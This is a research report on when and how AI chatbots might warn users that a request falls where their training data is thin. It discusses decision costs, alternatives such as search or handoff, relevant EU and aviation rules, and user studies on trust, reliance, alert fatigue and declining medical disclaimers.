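With 10 percent false alarms, warnings are the best option only if a missed error would take up about 9 to 38 minutes of the user's time. Below that range, never warning is better, because checking the flagged answers wastes more time than it saves. Above it, users should check every answer, because more than half of the errors are on well-covered subjects and most of those get no warning. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent extends the range down to about 4 minutes but hardly changes the upper end.

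In the bottom row, the detector with more false alarms does better. Its 95 false warnings send users to check answers on well-covered subjects, and about five of those answers are wrong.

For a single request, the calculation needs p, the probability that coverage is thin. If a missed error costs 20 minutes, warning pays when

0.60 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) > 2 ÷ 20

which means that p has to exceed only about 9 percent. A developer who trains a model with the coverage reward described earlier could use that figure as the threshold t.

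Coverage matters in this formula only because models make more mistakes on thin requests. If a model were equally accurate on thin and well-covered requests, p would cancel out. Coverage can also stop mattering when a model is wrong too often on both. BLOOM got about 45 percent of trivia questions wrong even when 10,000 documents contained the subject and the answer, so under these assumptions its users should have checked every answer.

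A reliable estimate of e would be enough to decide when to warn, without a coverage score. The score can still help when the model is confidently wrong. It can also help the system choose how to handle a doubtful answer, because more information is more likely to fix the answer when coverage is thin.

### Searching first

A message to the user is one of several responses that a low coverage score could trigger.

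| Response | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A user who can check the answer | The user's time |
| Web or database search | A good source on the subject | Delay, and the risk of a misleading page |
| Clarifying question | A user who has the missing detail | An extra exchange |
| Transfer to a person | Somebody available who knows more | Wages and waiting |
| Abstention | Nothing | The right answers that users lose |

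Search can make thin training data irrelevant because the model reads the answer instead of recalling it, as DeepSeek did when Wu and Xiao gave it definitions of workplace jargon. Search also takes little of the user's time. If it takes the equivalent of six seconds and reliably corrects errors, then under the formula searching is the better choice whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 0.5 percent, which is true of every request in the example.

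It doesn't reliably correct errors, though. Sometimes nobody has published the answer, as with a village doctor whose name survives only in a parish ledger. The few pages on an obscure subject may also be wrong or copy one another, and a model trained on little else about the subject has less to compare them with.

Search also helps little with tasks that need skill more than facts. No web page records whether one particular Urdu sentence follows from another, and a model that reads Urdu badly will read Urdu search results badly too. A manual can help a model write in a rare programming language, but it doesn't replace having seen thousands of working programs.

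A page can also look like a good source without containing the answer. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions built from 2,000 news articles published in 2024. GPT-4o-mini listed each article's main claims. The researchers hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess what was missing. They kept the guesses that the article didn't support and turned them into questions. An article about football injuries, for example, led to a question about why the Minnesota Vikings drafted Justin Jefferson, which the article never discussed.

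These questions easily misled search tools. Across five tools, the article a question was based on didn't contain the answer, yet it ranked first in 46 to 56 percent of searches and in the top ten in 75 to 85 percent.

Six language models then received each question with its article. A response passed if it made clear that the article didn't answer the question, and failed if it attempted an answer at any point.

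| Model | Plain instruction | Two examples | Told to reason, and to say if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 92% |

Peng and colleagues credit the results in the last column to step-by-step reasoning. But that prompt also told the models to say when a question couldn't be answered, which may explain much of the gain. Current models may do better than these older ones. Even so, the result is a reason to check what a search found before dropping the warning. Probes on three of the smaller models identified unanswerable questions better than the models did when asked directly, so a developer could run such a probe after each search.

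Systems also have to decide when to search. A system that searches only when the model is uncertain will miss cases where the model is sure of a wrong answer. In Min and colleagues' tests, this happened with a film director, whose name their count-based trigger flagged but a method based on internal signals did not. A simpler rule for recent events is to search for anything after the training cutoff, as Anthropic instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do in its prompt.

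A search also lets the system tell the user something more useful than a remark about training data, such as "None of the pages I found gives the score of the final." The user can verify that statement.

### Asking the user, or handing over to a person

Sometimes the user has the missing information. Peng and colleagues mention a question about how many sacks Clay Matthews had in his career. Two American football players have that name, Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. A coverage score for the name would mix the two men, and a search might find either. Asking which one the user means takes a few seconds and improves both the score and the search. In the contract example, it makes sense to ask the user for the page that defines "Trademarks".

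Other cases call for a person with more expertise. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for decisions such as which interest rate to offer a borrower, which learns from records of past human decisions. A trained router sends each new case to the algorithm or a person, whichever it predicts will do better.

The router learned from the same records as the algorithm, so it is also unreliable on unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues therefore put an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in front of it, and every case the detector flags goes straight to a person.

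They caution that the algorithm may still beat the person on some flagged cases, especially those close to the training data. To address this, they propose collecting a small set of cases after deployment, calculating the total reward each possible cut-off would have earned on them, and keeping the cut-off with the highest total. This requires knowing how those cases turned out.

Gao and colleagues ran a simulation that shows why the cut-off matters. They moved the training data further and further from the test data, measuring the distance in standard deviations of one input, and added up the rewards.

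| Shift | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Team, no detector | Team with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

At the smallest shift, the detector made the team slightly worse, though by less than the margin of error. At the largest shift, the team with the detector did best, even though the person alone did worse than the algorithm alone, so a weaker decision-maker can still be the better choice for the strangest cases. That gain is also tentative, because the two teams' margins of error just touch. The simulated person was designed to do equally well at every shift, while real experts find some cases unfamiliar too.

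In a test with real people's labels on passages from biomedical papers, the team scored 327 without the detector and 425 with it when 30 percent of the data was used for training. The second score matched what the people scored alone, because the tuned system sent them every case. That was the right decision for this data, but the result is better evidence that the system can recognise a bad algorithm than that it can divide the work well.

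The right choice depends on the cost of a person's time. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on the same material without the shift and varied the cost of a human decision, with a correct decision worth 1. When human decisions cost nothing, the team did as well as people alone. At a cost of 0.1 per decision, the team scored 240, compared with 220 for people and 231 for the algorithm. At 0.5, the system used only the algorithm.

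A bank with loan officers could use this design, but a chatbot that answers trivia for millions of people usually has nobody to pass the question to. If the question is about Finnish women's basketball, the user may be the person most likely to know the answer. Such a chatbot can abstain as a last resort, when the user can't check an answer, search has failed and an error would be serious, as with a child's dose of medicine.

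### Wording the message

A developer who does decide to warn still has to choose a form. For a question about the winning score in a Finnish basketball final, the options might look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Standing notice | "This assistant can make mistakes." |
| Label | "Limited training data" |
| Sentence | "There may have been little training text about this league, so check the score." |
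| Reason | "The training text may have included few sources in Finnish." |

A standing notice is true and takes almost no effort, but it is the same for a question about Einstein's birthday as for one about the Finnish final, so it can't help the user choose which answer to check. A label can distinguish the two and takes a second to read, but many users won't know what limited training data implies, whereas the sentence tells them what to do about it.

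Giving the reason for a warning can help the user find a better remedy. If the training data included few Finnish sources, for example, the user could look for a Finnish newspaper report. But the reason given can be wrong, because a detector may correctly find that an input is unusual without identifying whether the language, the date or the fact itself is rare. Asking the model to explain won't solve this, since it would probably be inferring what it was trained on. The reason should come from whatever produced the score, such as a count of training documents by language.

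The wording also has to match how likely coverage is to be thin. In the earlier example, a 9 percent chance of thin coverage was enough to justify a warning. If a system said coverage *is* thin whenever the chance was 9 percent, it would be wrong 91 percent of the time. Saying coverage "may be thin" is accurate, and the system could keep firmer wording for cases where the probability is high.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses the same trade-off between brevity and detail. Its example of a good short message is a tornado alert, in which forecasters name the danger and tell people to act. They leave out their reasons because speed matters more, although Phillips and colleagues note that a little extra information may help with people who disregard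 alerts. An engineer debugging a system has time for a long report. Chatbots can show a short label and give a fuller reason to users who ask. Learning how these forms affect people's decisions requires experiments with users.

### What rules and standards ask for

Phillips and colleagues also propose a "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system should operate only "under conditions for which it was designed" and when it has enough confidence in its output. They illustrate both conditions with a program that identifies birds. It should reply that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image quality is too low when given a blurry picture of a bird. The program withholds an identification in both cases, so the principle is closer to abstention than to a warning.

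A true case of thin coverage, unlike either of these, would be a sharp photo of a species with only three pictures in the training set. The program might identify it correctly, and if its confidence was high enough, the principle would let it answer without mentioning the three pictures. The principle is also hard to apply to a general chatbot, which is designed for almost any subject. It is a non-binding proposal for systems that are meant to be explainable. Phillips and colleagues also warn that describing a system's limits can expose how it works, which gives developers a commercial reason to say less.

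Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must tell the organisations that use them, including the systems' capabilities and limitations. It is law, but its main requirements don't yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

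The amendments do not change the text of Article 13, but the European Commission may limit how the article applies to some products where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products.

Another amendment may help more where training data is thin. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". A provider that knew its model was weak in Urdu would have to tell a firm that was turning it into a hiring tool. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

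Both duties concern information given to a company about a system as a whole. Neither requires warning a user that training data is thin for a particular request, and most everyday chatbot questions fall outside the high-risk rules.

Aviation guidance comes closer to checking each input. In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls for an "operational design domain", a defined range of conditions for the machine-learning part of a system. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give altitude, lighting and weather as examples of such conditions. They summarise the certification guidance as requiring that these conditions be monitored during operation and checked to see that they match the training distribution. If developers had trained a camera-based landing system only on images taken between 10 am and 2 pm, a monitor could flag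 its use at dusk.

EASA presents its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. For now, EASA also limits the damage more bluntly, by accepting machine learning only outside the most safety-critical functions.

EASA is preparing formal rules. It opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It wrote the specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 13. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA still asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and lists performance monitoring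 as one way to provide it.

A chatbot can identify the language of a request and often the date of the event in question, much as an aircraft's instruments show its altitude and the time of day. It has no similar way to measure how obscure a subject is, such as a village doctor. A developer could publish tested limits for language and date and check every request against them, which would be a modest version of what aviation regulators ask for.

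## Whether warnings improve people's decisions

The calculation of when a warning is worthwhile assumed that users check every flagged answer and no others. Real users may skip some flagged answers and check some unflagged ones, so the assumption needs testing on people. Researchers measure three outcomes in such tests. Trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how far they follow its output when deciding. Accuracy is how often their final choices are right, whatever the system suggested.

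A warning can change users' trust in a chatbot, their reliance on its answers, or the accuracy of their decisions without changing the other two. Someone might trust a chatbot more for admitting that it may have had little training text about a Finnish basketball league, but still copy down a wrong score. Lower reliance isn't always an improvement, because a person who ignores a correct answer may end up with a wrong one.

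### What people do without a warning

Warnings would be unnecessary if people noticed on their own when a case was unlike the training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this on three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. In the first, people read a defendant's profile and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they read a similar profile and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

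The researchers trained simple models only on defendants older than about 25 and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out-of-distribution (OOD). Each participant judged ten familiar cases and ten OOD ones, with no label to tell them apart. The table shows how often unaided people and the models alone were right.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, OOD | Model, OOD |
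|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

These figures show the limits of what a warning could have achieved. If a perfect detector had flagged every OOD case and persuaded people to ignore the model on those cases, they would have done about 1 point better on pretrial release than by following the model. On professions, they would have done 8 points worse, even though the warning was accurate, because the model still outperformed them on biographies shorter than any it had trained on. Checking another source might have helped, but participants had none.

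In both defendant tasks, people agreed with the model roughly 10 points less often on OOD cases. Agreement also fell in the group that never saw the model's predictions, so at least part of the drop must come from people and the model making different predictions about young defendants, rather than from people sensing that the model was less reliable. For professions, agreement was slightly higher on OOD cases, perhaps because a short biography gave people less reason to overrule the model.

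Chiang and Yin studied the same problem in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on a model more when the inputs were out-of-distribution, even though it performed worse on them. This may be because inputs that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, and people rely more on advice when they are unsure. The direction of the effect differed between the two experiments, but neither is a reason for developers to assume that users will notice thin coverage unaided.

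Liu and colleagues also tested explanations. Some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants were more likely to call the help useful than people who saw a fixed explanation, but they were no more accurate and agreed with wrong predictions just as often. In the pretrial release task, they were also less likely to say their decisions depended on prior convictions, one of the most predictive facts in the profile.

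### Flagging unusual cases

The most encouraging results come from experiments in which people correct a model's numerical predictions. In *Warnings and Endorsements* (a 2024 working paper, since published in a journal), DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found that people make similar corrections to typical and atypical cases, although they should correct the atypical ones more.

For example, suppose a model undervalues ordinary houses by $10,000 and unusual ones by $50,000. Someone who sees a mixture might add $30,000 to every estimate, which is too much for the ordinary houses and too little for the unusual ones. In the first experiment, participants who saw both kinds of case were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

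In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning whenever a case was an outlier relative to the training data. The warning reduced their predictions' distance from the best prediction by an average of 35 percent. An endorsement, which told people that a case was typical of the training data, reduced it by 28 percent. Showing both kinds of message reduced it by 49 percent.

Combining the two experiments gives a rough sense of scale. If people who saw only one kind of house missed the best prediction by $10,000 on average, people who saw a mixture would miss it by about $24,000 to $28,000. Warnings would bring that down to between $16,000 and $18,000, and warnings with endorsements to between $12,000 and $14,000. Together, the two messages would remove about four fifths of the extra error.

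*Warnings and Endorsements* provides the best evidence that a coverage warning can improve decisions. People saw messages about how a case compared with the training data, not about how likely the prediction was to be right, and the experiments measured the quality of the final prediction. A third experiment found that the messages still worked for cases just outside the training range ("fringeliers"), which real detectors have the most trouble with.

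Chatbot users are in a harder position, partly because obscurity is harder to measure than floor area. The answers they get are also harder to correct. People can improve a price estimate by raising or lowering it, but someone who learns that a birthday is doubtful has to find the right date elsewhere.

Endorsements are also riskier for a chatbot. A note that the training data covered a subject well would be accurate for the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and it could make the user more likely to believe the superstition.

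A system that shows only warnings may still lead users to trust its other answers more. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which researchers told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases, including groups where it did badly. The descriptions could improve the joint performance of people and AI, but people also relied more on the AI for cases that had no description, apparently because they took the lack of a caution as a good sign.

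If coverage warnings have the same effect, missing a thin request does extra harm, because the user will trust the answer more than if there were no warnings. The benefit of the descriptions also depended on how obvious the AI's failures were and on whether people could correct output they knew was wrong. People's ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't change significantly, so a developer who tested the descriptions only with a satisfaction survey would have concluded that they had no effect.

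### A familiarity score labelled "confidence"

Park and colleagues, who ran OOD detectors on three medical models, also studied how people respond to a detector's score. They showed 192 online workers 24 simulated results each from apps for skin growths, lung sounds and Parkinson's tremor. Half of the results came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, which was actually an OOD score rescaled so that about 95 percent of familiar inputs would get 90 or more. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

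Ratings of trust and willingness to act both rose when the score was high and fell when it was low. The effect was larger for trust (r = 0.39) than for willingness to act (r = 0.18). By convention, an r of 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. In this experiment, high scores raised the ratings more than low scores lowered them. For trust, r was 0.48 for high scores and 0.32 for low ones.

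The decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't measure whether they were correct. Participants knew that the images and recordings weren't their own, and bad choices had no consequences for them. Some may also have distrusted a result because the input itself looked wrong, as a photo of a face would in a skin-growth app. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores to inputs at random in a future study, which would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the input.

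The label also gave participants reason to mistake a measure of familiarity for a measure of how much to trust the result. Most of the older skin images, which the Mahalanobis detector failed to flag, would have scored 90 or more, even though the model was less accurate on them. People who trust a high score would have been more confident in those diagnoses than people who saw no score.

Participants may also have learned something about the models from the scores. After seeing the results for each app, they picked which of five new inputs the model would handle confidently. The researchers graded each selection by dividing the number of inputs it shared with the correct selection by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion, where 1 is a perfect match. Every participant had already seen the scores, so it is unknown how well they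 would have done without them.

### Telling people about the training data

A developer could describe the training data to users in general terms and leave them to judge whether their request fits. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi tested something similar with 175 adults in *Misplaced Trust* (2020). Participants told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, or decided which of two photos showed the larger crowd. For some questions they also saw a model's recommendation. Some recommendations came with four short videos, either optional or required, about the model's training data, design, accuracy on that kind of question, and raw output for that question.

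Without a recommendation, people identified 59 percent of the animals correctly. A correct recommendation raised that by 31 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 36. Participants saw equal numbers of each, so the advice did slightly more harm than good, though the models would have been right more often in normal use.

When participants had to watch all four videos, they followed the recommendation more often than when they saw it alone, by 4 percentage points on animals and 8 on crowds. Only the difference on crowds was statistically significant. The videos didn't improve accuracy, even on questions where the images were dark or blurry or where the model's output barely favored one answer.

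Participants who watched the training-data video during a question were also more likely to follow wrong advice that looked normal. This result is less certain because some participants chose which videos to watch, and those who chose this one may already have been inclined to believe the model. It is still a reason to doubt that general disclosure helps.

The experiment didn't test a coverage warning, because the training-data video described the data as a whole and didn't tell viewers whether a given picture was unlike the training pictures. Suresh and colleagues found, however, that some people misread signs of weakness in a single case. When the model's output was nearly undecided or the image was poor, participants who scored low on maths and logic tended to follow the wrong recommendation more often after seeing the output. On the animal questions, those with high scores tended to follow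 it less. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but they favour a plain sentence such as "check the score" over a number that users have to interpret.

Doctors have seen an alert much closer to a coverage warning. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which four radiologists and four other physicians saw a mock-up of an AI tool for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. One alert warned that certain X-rays differed from the model's training data. These X-rays appeared to be of children, and a model trained on adults can make mistakes on them.

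All four non-radiologists wanted the alert in a future system, but only one of the four radiologists did. The researchers suggest that non-specialists depend more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. Four of the eight doctors said the alert had led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. One doctor dismissed it as the AI "making an excuse for itself", another thought the confidence figure was enough, and a third had to read the alert several times to understand it. A longer version with examples of typical training images did not persuade anyone.

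These are opinions from eight people, so they are weak evidence about accuracy. The researchers then ran a larger study with 33 radiologists but left this alert out, partly because it needed redesigning. They tested alerts for very high and very low model confidence instead. Each radiologist judged nine X-rays with alerts on and nine with them off, and the alerts made no measurable difference to accuracy. There was little room for improvement, because on the eight X-rays where the model's confidence was extreme, the radiologists got seven right on average before they saw its advice. The study therefore doesn't show whether such alerts help with difficult cases.

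### What confidence figures do

Coverage warnings should be judged against simple confidence figures. The closest study so far to a direct comparison is *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). In it, 272 people predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000, given facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 cases, with advice from an AI that was right on 32 of them, and received $4 plus a bonus of up to $4.

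One group had no adviser, and another saw only the adviser's predictions. A third group also knew that the adviser was right 80 percent of the time. A fourth saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw its "accuracy for similar individuals". To produce this last figure, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to sort people into groups by how often the adviser was wrong about them. Like a coverage warning, the figure shows users when a case belongs to a type the adviser handles badly. But it is based on past errors rather than the number of training examples, so it would be high for a type of case that was rare in the training data but that the adviser usually got right.

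People without an adviser got 78.0 percent of the cases right. The other groups scored 79.0 percent with predictions only, 79.6 with the general accuracy figure, 82.5 with confidence, and 81.5 with accuracy for similar people. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no adviser, and the difference between those two was too small to be meaningful.

The average scores don't show an unwelcome side effect. The researchers chose the adviser's eight errors so that four came with suitably low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. The table gives estimates, based on their regression results, of how often a 37-year-old who got eight of ten practice cases right would follow the advice.

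| What the participant saw | Advice right | Advice wrong, low figure | Advice wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Prediction and confidence | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 97% | 47% | 91% |

(People in the first row didn't see the figures. Their percentages are for the same cases.)

Low confidence figures made people more sceptical of wrong advice, but high figures made them less sceptical of advice that was just as wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out over the eight errors, and almost all of the improvement came from people following good advice more often. A developer who expects a message mainly to stop people believing falsehoods could therefore be disappointed, even if average scores go up.

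Reliance changed in this experiment, but answers to the trust questions didn't differ significantly between groups. Behzad and colleagues also told participants after every case whether they had been right. This feedback lets people learn how reliable a figure is, but chatbot users rarely get it.

Telling users a system's overall accuracy may be enough to improve their decisions when that accuracy is low. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell which contestants were lying. With a poor AI adviser whose accuracy they didn't know, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers told them how accurate the adviser was. A good adviser helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. A single accuracy figure would help less with a chatbot that is usually right but weak on scattered subjects.

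Accurate confidence figures don't always lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an initial study that people could do better when an AI appeared more confident than it was, even if its original confidence was well calibrated. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, since exaggerated confidence then moves them closer to the right amount. The finding doesn't justify deceiving users, who couldn't tell a justified 95 percent from an inflated one. But it does mean that a true warning about thin training data could make decisions worse when people already rely on the AI too little, as it might have done with the short biographies.

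### The trial that is missing

None of these experiments compares a coverage warning with a confidence figure on a language model's answers. A trial to compare them would need at least four groups of users: one that sees no message, one that sees a coverage warning, one that sees a confidence figure, and one that sees both. It should use a model with public training text, such as OLMo, so that the researchers could verify every coverage warning.

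The choice of questions matters most. If nearly every thin question also had low confidence, the two messages would appear on the same answers and the trial couldn't separate them. But if the researchers made coverage unrelated to errors, participants would be right to ignore the warning. This set of 40 questions avoids both problems:

| Questions | Coverage | Confidence | Model's answer | Message shown to the group that gets both |
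|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Dense | High | Right | None |
| 4 | Dense | High | Wrong | None |
| 4 | Dense | Low | Right | Confidence |
| 4 | Dense | Low | Wrong | Confidence |
| 4 | Thin | High | Right | Coverage |
| 4 | Thin | High | Wrong | Coverage |
| 4 | Thin | Low | Wrong | Both |

Each message would flag 12 answers, eight of them wrong, so neither would have an advantage. Participants would see the model's answer and either accept it or spend two minutes checking it against a reference source. They would earn $1 for every correct final answer and could leave as soon as they finished, so errors would lower their earnings and checks would keep them there longer.

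If people checked every flagged answer and no others, and every check succeeded, they would get 60 percent right with no message, 80 percent with either message alone and 90 percent with both. People who saw both messages would make eight more checks than those who saw only confidence messages, and would get four more answers right. They would earn an extra $4 for 16 more minutes of work, or $15 an hour.

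A fifth group should see the coverage warning on 12 answers chosen at random. If they checked all of these, they would catch about five errors and get 72 percent right. More than half of the apparent benefit of the coverage warning would then come simply from prompting people to check something. A trial without this group would give the warning credit for what any interruption could achieve. (Participants would have to agree beforehand that some messages might be inaccurate, and the researchers should explain afterwards.)

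The researchers should report all three outcomes. They could measure trust with a rating at the end, reliance as the share of answers people accept without checking, and correct decisions as the share of final answers that are right. They should report reliance separately for right and wrong answers. Reliance on the four wrong answers that get no message is especially important, because it would show whether warnings elsewhere make people less careful.

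Real participants won't check everything a message flags. If they checked one flagged answer in five, adding coverage warnings to confidence messages would raise accuracy by only 2 points. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's scores was about 9 points. With the same variation, a trial would need about 320 people per group, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Liu and colleagues recruited nearly 1,600 people for each of their tasks. With about 50 people per group, as in the income experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of around 5 points or more.

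A second trial should test people at their own work, because the first would contain far more wrong answers than most users see and participants would know it was a test. Programmers would be a good choice, since a company could randomly assign them to see coverage warnings, confidence messages, both or neither when they ask for code that uses rarely discussed libraries. The researchers could then count how many faults reached the finished program and how much time the programmers spent checking.

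## How warnings come to be ignored or gamed

People may stop reading a warning after months of seeing it, and a trial that lasts an hour can't show whether they do. Developers and the organisations that use their systems may also gain by warning users too often or too rarely, or by warning only some of them.

### Getting used to the message

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 study, tracked it for three weeks in 102 students using their own Android phones. Each weekday the students had to install and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data.

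The students refused 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 64 percent by the end. The final figure was 55 percent for students who always saw the same design and 76 percent for those who saw a design that kept changing. A break of a day or more restored some of their caution. At the end, the students still rated the risky permissions about 6 out of 7 for concern, so they still cared about the risk, but many had probably stopped reading the messages. Only about 37 percent of the messages listed a risky permission, which is close to the 32 percent of warnings that were true in the earlier example of a detector with a 10 percent false alarm rate.

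Habituation could reverse the result of that example. The detector with more false alarms did better when a missed error lost the user 100 minutes, assuming users checked every flagged answer. It also gives more than twice as many warnings as the detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If users check 80 percent of the answers flagged by the quieter detector, they have to check at least 73 percent of those flagged by the noisier one for it to do as well. A drop of 8 points would make the noisier detector worse, and the drop among students who saw an unchanging design was 32 points.

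### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have years of experience with ignored warnings. Prescribing software alerts doctors when, for example, they order a drug that may interact badly with another, and they can usually override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49 to 96 percent for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87 percent. For drug allergy alerts, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites an override rate of 86.3 percent, which rose over time.

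Doctors are right to override many of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 7.3 percent of the 382 medication alerts reviewed were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably too low for alerts in general. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, which can lead doctors to miss the few alerts that could prevent harm.

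Habituation isn't inevitable, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a much narrower alert, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63 percent of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers and 96 percent (calculated from the published counts) when the patient didn't. This suggests they weighed the alert against what they knew about the patient.

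The force of an alert seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, compares three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The warning levels covered different kinds of problem, and lower-risk problems often got reminders, so the difference can't be due only to how forceful the warnings were. Still, a coverage warning under a chatbot's answer is most like a reminder, because it doesn't stop the user from carrying on.

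Sending fewer alerts can help. The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them insignificant. The centre cut alerts by 75 percent, and acceptance improved. Even if the centre removed only insignificant alerts, about two thirds of the 12 left per admission would still have been insignificant.

Interrupting people can also work when the alert is specific. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compares a period when an alert about sinusitis ran silently with one when it interrupted the doctor. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7 to 30 percent, and doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. The study did not use random assignment, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.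 Hospitals have also tried requiring doctors to give a reason for each override, and using software to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to dismiss. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, notes that the evidence for these measures comes from single sites and shows mainly that they are feasible.

Frequent and irrelevant messages probably lose their effect in AI assistants too, but doctors' override rates may not carry over. Doctors have training and the patient's notes, so they often have a good reason to override an alert. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has much less to weigh a warning against. A drug alert can also suggest another drug or dose, while a coverage warning often leaves the user to find a better source. And a doctor has to click to dismiss an alert, whereas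 a chatbot user can ignore a warning by doing nothing. These differences suggest that chatbot users would ignore warnings more often than doctors do, and for worse reasons.

### Disclaimers on medical answers

Medical disclaimers are a general warning that chatbots now give less often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't replace one. The only 2022 model included such a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

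The reported share of answers about medical images that carried a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit the same study's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to its answers on 27 percent of mammograms, 69 percent of chest X-rays and 26 percent of skin images, which brings the average for the four 2025 models to about 10 percent.

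The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which is very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97 percent advised the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89 percent of its replies in the second advised seeing a professional outright. So a reply can omit the model's limits and still include advice on what to do, which is arguably the more useful part of a warning.

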